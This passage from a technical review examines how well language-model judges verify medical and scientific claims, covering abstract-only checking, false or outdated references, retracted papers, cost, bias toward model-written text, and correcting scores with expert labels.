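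Trial abstracts mentioned harms only slightly more often after a 2004 guideline on reporting them. *Spin on adverse effects in abstracts of systematic reviews of orthodontic interventions* cites an overview in which 47% of abstracts mentioned harms before the guideline and 54% did afterwards. A verifier that reads only the abstract will often return "not enough information" for a true claim about a side effect. It would be worse to treat an abstract that doesn't mention harms as support for a claim that the drug is safe.

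Abstracts can also make a treatment look better than the trial showed. Researchers call this spin, and a common form is emphasizing a favorable secondary result when the main result was not significant. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found spin in 40 of 51 abstracts of trials whose main result was not significant. A verifier could read such an abstract correctly and still accept a claim that the full results do not support.

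Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, looked for a similar effect across several fields. He had an open model from OpenAI rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly articles from eight journals stated their main result. In six journals, including one on healthcare, the articles stated it less strongly in the discussion than in the abstract. The two exceptions covered the humanities and the social sciences. No person checked the ratings, and all eight journals belong to one publisher, so this is weaker evidence than the counts of missing harms.

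There is less evidence about subgroups, such as older patients or those with a second disease. *Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* reviewed 30 trials and found that subgroup analyses appeared mostly in the results and discussion sections. Even the full text may not settle a claim about a subgroup, because only 11 of the trials tested whether the treatment's effect differed between subgroups.

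### Reading the full article

The measured gains from giving a verifier the full article are small, although doing so should solve these problems. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 91 sentences that cite scientific articles. In the first condition, the models read only the abstract. In the second, they also received passages from the full text if the abstract had left them undecided.

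| Model | Accuracy with the abstract | Accuracy with full-text passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% | 82.4% |

With 91 items, each figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so none of these changes is clear on its own. GPT-5.4 may have gained most because it was the most cautious. In a larger set of 565 claims, it answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to make the opposite error, deciding too early and so never reaching the full text. It found support for 34% of the claims that the abstract did not settle.

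Sadeghi and colleagues used this difference to design a two-stage system. GPT-5.4 reads the abstract and gives a verdict if it can. Otherwise, a search program selects the two most relevant passages from the full text and GPT-4 decides. The system settled 61 of the 91 claims from the abstract and got 57 of them right. For the other 30, the second stage produced 13 corrections and 7 new errors, and left 10 claims undecided, 9 of them correctly. Overall accuracy was 86.7%.

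Some of the seven "errors" may be correct verdicts, because the dataset's labels describe only what the abstract supports. The test can therefore understate the value of the full text. A fairer test would need labels from people who had read the whole article.

The choice of passages also affects the verdict. When a language model, rather than the search program, selected them, accuracy was only 83.3%, and the system passed more claims that it should have left undecided. The researchers suggest that the model picked passages that were on the right topic but were not strong evidence.

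The full text is often unavailable. The system found it for 81% of the 412 articles in the dataset, compared with 95% for abstracts. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking citations in manuscripts, sometimes retrieved only the free first pages of a paywalled article and then returned "not supported" instead of warning that it could not read the rest. A verifier should report which parts of an article it has read, so that an editor can tell whether the evidence might be in the unread parts.

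## When the judge ignores the reference, or the reference is wrong

A judge can have the relevant article and still give the wrong verdict, either because it relies on its own knowledge instead or because the article is wrong. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. A judge that always follows its reference will repeat the reference's errors, but if it often overrules the reference, it may reject a correct finding that is newer than its training data.

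### References with a false answer

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how 13 judges grade when the reference is false. Their questions came from four datasets, including SciQ, a set of science exam questions. For each question, they swapped the reference answer for a false one. GPT-4o then wrote two sentences, one with the original answer and one with the false answer. One question asks what Iceland is made up of. The original reference is "volcanoes" and the false one is "glaciers", which gives four combinations:

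| Reference | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | Volcanoes | Correct |
| Volcanoes | Glaciers | Incorrect |
| Glaciers | Glaciers | Correct |
| Glaciers | Volcanoes | Incorrect |

The judge's task is to grade against the reference, so it should accept "glaciers" when the reference says so. Lee and colleagues measure how far a judge falls short of this with the "reference-polarity accuracy gap":

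gap = (accuracy with original references) − (accuracy with swapped references)

Half of the answers match the reference and half do not, so a judge would score 50% by guessing. A gap of 0 means the judge follows false references as well as it follows true ones.

Some of the false answers were random answers to other questions in the same dataset, matched only by type, such as a person or a number. GPT-5 wrote the others as plausible errors, and the team kept only those that all 13 judges recognized as wrong. The table shows results for seven of the judges on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns cover only the swapped references.

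| Judge | Accuracy, original references | Accuracy, swapped references | Accepted the matching false answer | Rejected the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 15% | 84% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94% | 75% |
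| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 93% | 24% |

When the reference was false, GPT-4o usually rejected both the true answer, which differed from the reference, and the false answer, which matched it. In effect, it required an answer to be true and to match the reference, so it passed almost nothing. The small thinking model accepted most answers that met either condition, so it failed almost nothing. Both models' accuracy was close to chance.

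### Why science questions suffered most

With random swaps, GPT-4o's gap was 48.7 points on SciQ and 27.1 on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about people. Lee and colleagues say the gap is larger on SciQ partly because science questions ask for precise facts that rarely change, so a judge has learned the answers well. They add that swapping in a random scientific term often produces nonsense, whereas a question about a person still makes sense when another person is swapped in.

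Other results support the first reason. The gap almost disappeared when the swapped reference was the judge's own wrong answer, so the judges could follow the instructions when nothing conflicted with their knowledge. The gap was also small on questions whose answers change quickly, and larger on long-standing facts.

The second reason limits how far the results apply to medicine. A faulty medical reference is more likely to contain an old dosage than a random word, so the plausible swaps are closer to what would happen in medicine. With those swaps, GPT-4o's score on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, a large drop but less than half the drop with random swaps.

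Lee and colleagues also tried to close GPT-4o's gap with different prompts. These are the gaps on SciQ, in percentage points:

| Prompt | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Instruction to rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority of several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 |

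Reasoning helped the judge when the reference contained a plausible error, but made it more likely to overrule the reference when the error was absurd. The team read 50 of the explanations from cases where reasoning had changed a right verdict to a wrong one, and GPT-4o had relied on outside knowledge in all 50. In one, the reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o rejected the reference in favor of Shere Khan and marked the answer that matched the reference as wrong.

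Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models are no less vulnerable, but their results support this only for model size. The gap on SciQ with random swaps grew from 42.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 57.6 for the 72-billion-parameter version. But GPT-5's gap was 2.3 points and never exceeded 2.8 on any dataset with either kind of swap. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B had a gap of 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Training a model to reason seems to help if the model is large enough, since the 4-billion-parameter thinking model improved by only about 4 points. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in too many ways for a comparison to show which change mattered. Still, GPT-5's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that this vulnerability is a fundamental limitation of language model judges.

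### The cost of following a false reference

Every swapped reference in this test is false, so a judge that follows it accepts a false answer and rejects a true one. If the labels reflected truth instead of agreement with the reference, each score with swapped references would become 100% minus the current score. GPT-5, which follows the references most closely, would have the lowest score, at 4.7%. GPT-4o would score 50.2%, about the same as random guessing.

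*No Free Labels* found the same trade-off, with wrong references leading judges to reject correct responses. Whether a judge should follow the reference depends on whether the reference or the judge's own knowledge is more likely to be wrong. Judges seem to overrule references most on well-known, stable facts, where their knowledge is most reliable. This can help with misprints in an answer key, but not with references that repeat an outdated view the judge also learned.

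Judges probably overrule ordinary references much less often. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts by hand and found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and accepted an answer that was right for a different reading of an ambiguous question.

### Studies that contradict each other

A judge can quote a single study accurately and still mislead its user, because other studies may have found the opposite. In *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of such cases, with 88,617 questions and evidence from 296,348 PubMed records. They searched a knowledge graph for pairs, such as a drug and a gene, that some PubMed articles link positively and others negatively. They turned each pair into a question with two to four abstracts, and a language model labeled how the abstracts relate to each other.

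Two reviewers then checked 5,000 of the questions. The team kept the 3,602 that both reviewers approved and that also passed an automated filter. Eight language models had to identify the relationship between the abstracts in each question.

| Relationship | Meaning | Questions | Identified correctly, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | The findings agree or complement each other | 1,440 | 80.5% |
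| Apparent conflict | Different study conditions explain the difference | 901 | 47.8% |
| Substantive conflict | Nothing in the abstracts explains the difference | 780 | 50.6% |
| Insufficient evidence | The abstracts do not answer the question | 481 | 76.7% |

The models tended to underestimate disagreement. They labeled 34.9% of substantive conflicts as apparent, and 29.7% of apparent conflicts as compatible. A judge that makes the first mistake would dismiss a real disagreement between studies, and could then accept a claim that some of those studies contradict.

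The models also had to answer the questions. For substantive conflicts, they had to choose the conclusion with better support and mention the opposing evidence. For example, some rat studies report that the heart hormone ANP stimulates the release of renin, which helps control blood pressure, while others report that ANP inhibits it. The reviewers chose inhibition.

Even when the prompt labelled the conflict as substantive and included instructions for handling it, the models reached the reviewers' conclusion in only 4.1–33.9% of cases. The four models that the researchers accessed through online services scored above 91% on each of the other three kinds of question. A language model that examined the failures classified 69% of them as failures to choose a conclusion and only 1.5% as misreadings of the evidence. With the extra instructions, the models chose a conclusion more often, but they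 also gave more unsupported reasons and contradicted themselves more.

The test's design partly explains the low scores. The prompt barred models from using "quality rankings", although they needed to weigh the strength of studies. When Zhang and colleagues clarified the instruction for one model, its agreement rose from 6 to 9 out of 100, too small a change to distinguish from chance. They also ran GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning turned off and Gemini 3.6 Flash with minimal reasoning, so both might do better in normal use.

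The reviewers' conclusions are also open to dispute. For one question, about a variant of the MTHFR gene and colorectal cancer, the reference answer is that the variant raises the risk. Gemini answered that it lowers the risk, citing a meta-analysis and a review from the supplied abstracts, and this counted as a failure. Under the usual rule that a meta-analysis outranks a single study, Gemini's answer was better supported. The formula used to propose reference answers to the reviewers had given original research slightly more weight than reviews.

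These models were answering questions rather than judging answers. A judge does not always have to choose a side, and its most useful verdict is often that the sources disagree. The models failed to recognize about half of the substantive conflicts, and that result matters more for judges.

### Superseded guidelines

Medical references also become outdated. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan in 2025, after the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. A judge that checks an answer against the previous edition would pass a recommendation for the drug and could cite a real guideline to support it. An expert answer from the same period would also be outdated, and readers would be less likely to notice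 its age.

A judge's own knowledge is an imperfect safeguard against a wrong reference. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed between editions of a guideline. Without documents, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines rather than dropping suddenly at the end of a model's training data, probably because newer advice appears in fewer training texts. Search tools changed accuracy by −3 to +14 percentage points.

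Adding the new guideline to the prompt does not fully solve the problem either. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to recommendations. They gave the models the old recommendation and evidence from its update, and asked for the current recommendation. A language model graded whether each answer recognized the change, was clinically correct and included everything in the revision.

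| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Many of the incomplete answers had minor omissions, but some left out a restriction on which patients should receive the treatment. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, a sample chosen to include more problem cases. They found that 144 did not fully include the revision, and 61 of those were clinically incorrect.

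Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. The rate was highest when the guideline update changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) and lower when it added a new one (3.0%). Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence cut the overall rate to 4.3% but did not significantly increase the share of complete answers. A judge given both editions may similarly detect that the guideline has changed, yet pass an answer that applies the new treatment to the wrong patients.

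### Retracted papers

A journal retracts an article when it no longer considers the findings reliable, but the original text remains in archives and training data. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted wide attention online. The journals had retracted them all at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models classified 82–88% of the articles as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, their explanation was usually partly or completely wrong.

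The models rarely made the opposite error of calling an article retracted when it wasn't. Given the full texts of 34,070 other articles, they did so only 55 times in about 49,000 usable verdicts. Three of those articles had been retracted and had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. The models recognized the retraction in eight of nine cases. A judge can therefore usually recognize a retraction if the text mentions it, but seldom from memory.

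Chatbots with web access do better but are still unreliable. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted articles, with five questions about each, starting with an overview of its topic and ending with why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for research, did so for none. Each tool's topic overviews included the retracted article without a warning for 2 to 8 of the 15 topics. The sample is small, and it includes the ten most cited retracted papers, which are easier to find than most.

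Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, used a larger set of 93 retracted articles on stem cells and asked models which study had reached each article's conclusion. GPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted articles and mentioned the retraction in about 46 of them. Grok 3 did so in 69 answers, according to the study's summary table, and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek based only one answer on a retracted article, but it invented references in 82. These results show that finding an article and identifying its retraction status are separate abilities. They do not measure how often retracted papers appear in ordinary answers, because every question was about the conclusion of a retracted article.

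Asking a judge to assess quality is also unlikely to make it notice the problem. Library Learning Space's *Study finds the chatbot doesn’t acknowledge concerns with problematic studies* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o mini wrote 6,510 evaluations of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers. None of the evaluations mentioned the retractions or other concerns.

### Guidelines that misquote their sources

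Even a current guideline can misreport the studies it cites. Jin and colleagues used Med-V1 to check 6,152 guideline articles from 2015 to 2025. They extracted about 57,000 statements that each cited a single study and compared each statement with the cited study's title and abstract. Med-V1 classified 54.2% of the statements as at least partly supported and about 5%, or roughly 2,700, as contradicted.

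Two annotators reviewed 100 of the apparent contradictions, half partial and half strong, and confirmed 32. The others included verifier errors, badly worded claims and cases where the abstract was not enough to decide. Of the confirmed errors, 17 concerned how well a treatment works. One guideline stated that leg exercises before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had reported no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

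If about a third of all the flagged statements were real errors, they would make up around 1.5% of the statements checked. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and nobody reviewed the statements that Med-V1 had not flagged. Studies of medical journals report much higher rates, but they also count less serious errors. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated from 28 studies that 25.4% of citations misreported their source in some way and that 11.9% did so seriously. An abstract from the Peer Review Congress reports no evidence of recent improvement.

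A judge that uses a guideline as its reference will pass any answer that repeats one of these errors, because it would have to read the cited trial to detect the error.

### Choosing and combining references

A developer can guard against faulty references with little extra work by accepting answers that match the reference and searching for further evidence only on those that do not. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that graded 624 general-knowledge answers against references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. For 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but correct according to annotators, judges with only the references gave an average score of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave averages of 0.65–0.78. In medicine, though, a match is weaker evidence that an answer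 is correct, because a language model that has learned an old recommendation will give answers that match an old guideline.

Using several sources protects against one bad study, but only if the sources are independent. Three reviews that include the same retracted trial are no safer than one. More sources also give the judge more to read and more disagreements to resolve, which current models do poorly. Even a correct extra source can do harm. In Kumar and colleagues' test, adding a reference summary removed most of the benefit of the full article.

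Developers can reduce these disagreements by ranking systematic reviews above single studies. A review weighs many trials together and usually assesses their quality, but it can be out of date or include retracted work. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found retracted trials in 4,095 meta-analyses from 847 systematic reviews, according to a summary in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. The retracted trials had changed the direction of the result in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Evidence from 68 distorted reviews had reached 157 guideline documents, and only 5% of reviews issued a correction after a retraction. These percentages apply to reviews already known to contain retracted trials, so they do not show how often reviews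 in general are affected.

A ranking must also account for whether a study fits the claim. Otherwise, a judge checking the claim about aprotinin in liver transplantation would rank the pooled heart surgery trials first.

A developer can attach a date and a retraction status to each reference more easily than a judge can recall them. Thelwall's results suggest that a clear notice in the text would often be enough for a judge to recognize a retraction. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* suggests that some academic search tools go further and push retracted papers far down their rankings, while Scopus AI and Web of Science Research Assistant exclude them. Exclusion keeps bad evidence out of the judge's prompt, but it also prevents the judge from warning that an answer relies on a retracted paper. Someone must also keep the dates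 and notices current. An older edition is still the right reference for a claim about what doctors recommended in 2018.

Finally, a judge could give separate verdicts on whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference may be wrong. This would avoid the confusion in GPT-4o's grading, where a single "incorrect" could mean either that the answer didn't match or that the reference was wrong. The drawback is that the judge may also flag correct references. Suppose 50 of 1,000 references are wrong, and the judge flags every reference that conflicts with its own knowledge. Suppose also that its knowledge is equally reliable whether the reference is right or wrong, and that it makes the same mistake as the reference whenever both are wrong.

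| Judge's knowledge is right for | Wrong references flagged | Right references flagged | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the facts | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 17% |
| 98% of the facts | 49 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 72% |

The second verdict is therefore worth an expert's time mainly for established facts. For a recent trial or a revised guideline, most flags would be false alarms, and the expert would do better to check for a newer edition or a retraction notice.

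## Cost, bias and correction with expert labels

Expert time is the most expensive part of checking answers, so developers use as little of it as they can. A verdict from a language model judge costs a few cents at most, but averaging thousands of verdicts doesn't remove a bias they share. Expert labels on a small sample can measure that bias and correct an overall score, though the correction can fail badly when developers compare systems.

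### What it costs to check one answer

When a judge checks claims one at a time, the cost of an answer is roughly:

cost = claims × (search + input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + expert time

A token is a word or part of a word, and providers charge for each one that a model reads or writes. Kumar and colleagues list prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose an answer makes 10 claims. For each claim, the instructions take 500 tokens and the verdict takes 200. An abstract has 500 tokens and a full article has 10,000.

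| Material given with each claim | Gemini 2.5 Flash, per answer | Claude Opus 4.8, per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 cents | 7.5 cents |
| One abstract | 0.8 cents | 10 cents |
| Five abstracts from a search | 1.4 cents | 20 cents |
| One full article | 3.7 cents | 57.5 cents |

Once the judge reads whole articles, most of the cost comes from the length of the source. Searching PubMed is free, but every search adds abstracts to read, and Saqlain's models searched about one and a half times per claim. Longer answers also cost more because they contain more claims to check. GPT-5.1's answers in the Cochrane benchmark made about 53 claims each, which would raise these figures fivefold.

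Checking all the claims in one prompt saves money because the judge reads the shared material only once. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, two of the three language models cost about 45% less when they judged a whole list of criteria at once, and the third cost 18% less.

Doctors in the Cochrane benchmark spent about six minutes labeling each claim, and the clinicians who labeled the VeriFact data averaged about two and a half minutes per verdict. At these rates, an expert would need between 25 minutes and an hour for the same 10 claims. Writing a reference answer is also slow, but developers can reuse it for every model they test. The professionals in *No Free Labels* took about an hour per question, or 10 minutes per response when six models answer, and less with more models.

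### A better judge or a better source

Kumar and colleagues' three judges differed 10- to 17-fold in price, but without the source their balanced accuracies on LLM-AggreFact differed by at most 0.022. Adding the source document improved balanced accuracy by far more. In the example above, Gemini with a full article costs half as much as Opus without a source. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that testing three judges cannot rule out a model that would close the gap, but a developer with a fixed budget should pay for the source before a more expensive judge.

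The judge may not need the whole source. For 166 of the RAGTruth answers, the team gave Gemini only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. Gemini found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the result missed the threshold the team had set beforehand. When Gemini received everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled.

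Sending Gemini only 11% of a 10,000-token article would cut the cost per answer from 3.7 cents to about 1 cent. The saving depends on finding the right sentences, and the wrong text can be worse than none. In a related test, using a source that belonged to a different answer increased false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

Numbering the source's sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 but also lowered recall by half a percentage point. Asking the judge to restate the source before judging summaries used more tokens and lowered accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665. Most of these results come from a single run with one judge.

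Kumar and colleagues also tested a method without a language model judge. They used DeBERTa, a small entailment model, to compare claims with source sentences, and a program linked the results into a graph that showed gaps and conflicts. On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph method found 92.7% of the marked errors and Gemini found 91.5%. The graph method also raised fewer false alarms, 5.6 per error-free answer compared with Gemini's 7.5. Without the graph, DeBERTa found only 64% of the errors.

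The graph failed on summaries, which paraphrase their source. It flagged 96% of the summaries with invented content but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.52. Answers for patients restate technical findings in everyday words, so the graph would probably flag many correct answers too. Training on medical examples may help, since Med-V1, a small verifier trained this way, was about as accurate as GPT-5.

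Classifiers that choose among fixed verdicts without writing text are another cheap option. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared two of them, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with the three language models on 5,003 verdicts about essays, dialogues, chemistry answers and medical conversations. Jev cost about six cents in total. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers, yet they were significantly more accurate than either one in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. But a classifier doesn't explain its verdict, so a clinician who doubts it has no reasoning to check.

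### An audit of judges in a German hospital

A judge's errors do more damage when they favor one kind of text. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) compared six judges with clinicians on German texts from a university hospital. They chose models that a hospital can run on its own computers, because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside servers.

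The judges scored summaries of medical reports and nursing notes for qualities such as accuracy, chose between a discharge summary written by a person and one written by a language model, and looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. For each of these three tasks, the researchers took a judge that agreed well with the clinicians and measured what would change if that judge replaced the clinicians.

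| Task | Effect of replacing the clinicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a summary | 57.2% of score categories changed | 48.5–64.8% |
| Choosing between two summaries | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9–58.4% |
| Finding errors | 10.2% of major or critical errors missed | 5–18% |

A difference of one point on a five-point scale counts as a changed category, so the 57.2% includes many small disagreements. However, most of the disagreements were in the same direction. For the accuracy of report summaries, the share of scores that were too high was 63.8 percentage points larger than the share that were too low. The judge that missed 10.2% of errors also raised many false alarms, and the weakest judge missed 87% of errors.

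Pakull and colleagues say the judge received a criterion and one or two texts, and they don't mention the patient's records. But some prompts presumably included source material, because one nursing criterion concerned stigmatizing language in the original notes. The audit does not compare judging with and without the records, so it cannot show how many of these errors the records would have prevented.

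The six judges saw each pair of discharge summaries in both orders, and swapping the order changed 17–34% of their verdicts. All of them switched to the model-written summary more often than to the human-written one, with odds ratios from 2.6 to 13.8. Pakull and colleagues conclude that every judge leaned towards model-written text.

A preference for whichever text comes first may explain part of this pattern. Magistral, the smallest judge, switched to the model's summary in 24% of cases and to the human's in 5%. The net difference of 19 points equals the drop in its accuracy when the human-written summary moved from first to second place.

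The overall choices are better evidence that the judge leans toward the model's summaries. Clinicians preferred the model's summary in 7.4% of comparisons, while gpt-oss-120b, the judge chosen for this task, picked it in 33.7%. But random mistakes would also raise the judge's share. Clinicians preferred the human's summary in 84.6% of comparisons, so most mistakes would favor the model.

One of the judges, Qwen3-235B, had written the model-written summaries. Other judges switched to those summaries more often than it did, so a preference for its own writing cannot be the main cause. The researchers suggest that judges favor stylistic features common to language models, and they cite earlier evidence that judges favor fluent style over factual correctness. Rewriting the human summaries in a model's style, without changing the facts, would test this directly.

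### Whether references reduce bias

A reference answer gives the judge something other than style to go by. In Badshah and Sajjad (2024), *Reference-Guided Verdict*, three models answered 300 general questions, then graded their own and one another's answers against references. The researchers found no significant tendency for judges to favor their own answers, which they attribute to the references. But every judge had a reference, so the experiment cannot show whether judges would have favored their own answers without one. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1 agreed less with the human majority when grading its own answers (kappa 0.69) than when grading the other two models' answers (0.87 and 0.93).

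The solar cell test is stronger evidence because it tested Claude both with and without the computed answers. Claude was far more lenient towards one system than towards those that searched text when it didn't have the computed answers. When it had them, nearly all its verdicts were right, so it could not have favored any system by much.

References were less effective in medicine. Most of the judges that had also answered the German flashcards favored their own answers, as GPT-4o did in MORQA. Belmadani and colleagues found that judges' agreement with experts varied with the model that wrote the answer.

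A reference probably limits bias most when it is enough to determine whether an answer is correct, as with a computed number. When several answers are acceptable, the judge must decide how far an answer may differ from the reference, and a preference for familiar text can affect that decision.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language models often share errors with one another and with classifiers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 84 of Jev's most confident wrong verdicts. The three language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50.3%. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these errors may be defensible, because human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 Jev items that more than one person rated.

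Shared errors also limit a common way of saving money, in which a cheap judge settles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Such a system, starting with Jev, matched the best language model at less than half its cost on seven of nine datasets, but it hardly improved accuracy. Even when the researchers used the correct labels to decide which cases to pass on, the largest gain over the best single judge was 2.7 percentage points, with the cheaper language models.

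Clinical studies have had similar results with voting. In the German audit, taking the majority verdict of three judges brought no measurable gain. *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, a news summary of a 2025 study by Croxford, Gao and colleagues, reports that several judges working together did no better than the best single judge and added complexity.

Badshah and Sajjad had more success with a majority vote of three judges that had correct reference answers. The vote agreed with people better than the best single judge did in five of nine tests, equally well in two and less well in two. Voting also helped the jury that checked discharge summaries for listed facts, but it may help less when the judges share a preference for a certain style.

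### Correcting a score with expert labels

A biased judge can still produce a useful overall score if experts measure how often it errs. Suppose that a share θ of the claims is true and that the judge passes a share s of true claims and a share f of false ones. Its observed pass rate is then:

p = θs + (1 − θ)f

Solving for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. If a strict judge passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a pass rate of 76% implies that (0.76 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 80% of the claims are true. The pass rate can also be too high, since the same judge would pass 48% of claims if only 40% were true.

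With a lenient judge that passes 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, the same true rate of 80% appears as 84%. The formula still recovers 80%, but it divides any sampling error in the pass rate by s − f. This multiplies the error by about 3.3 (1/0.3), compared with about 1.4 (1/0.7) for the strict judge. The difference s − f is called Youden's J and is the shrinking factor in Collot and colleagues' formula.

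The expert sample adds uncertainty too, because it provides only estimates of s and f. If the judge rates n claims, and experts label m₁ true claims and m₀ false ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

Suppose the judge rates 1,000 claims and experts label 200 other claims, of which 160 are true and 40 are false. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the strict judge and 18 for the lenient one. Averaging the expert labels alone gives a margin of only 5.5 points.

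Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge with expert labels beats using the same number of expert labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on true and false claims and rates an unlimited number of them, its balanced accuracy must be at least 0.85 when half the claims are true. The same formula gives a minimum of about 0.89 when 80% of the claims are true. The judges on LLM-AggreFact fell short of both figures, even when they had the document. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

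The correction is more attractive when developers can reuse the labels. If s and f stay the same as a system improves, one set of 200 labels can correct many later scores. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay constant.

### When error rates differ between systems

A judge that favors one system's style may pass more of that system's false claims. Correcting its scores with error rates pooled across systems then counts those extra passes as true claims. In the solar cell test, Claude, judging without the computed answers, passed 69% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones across all six systems. It put the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, but the true figure was 52.6%. Correcting with the pooled rates gives (0.664 − 0.11)/(0.69 − 0.11), or about 96%, which is three times as far from the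 true figure as the uncorrected score.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can produce a wrong ranking that looks certain. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges graded the answers, and Fiedler estimated Gemma's lead in several ways.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
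|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, with separate expert labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, where it did little better than chance. With shared error rates, the 95% intervals for both judges lay entirely below zero, so the wrong model appeared clearly ahead. With separate error rates, it no longer did, but the intervals were about 100 points wide.

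PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the expert labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

θ = e + λ(p_rest − p_sample)

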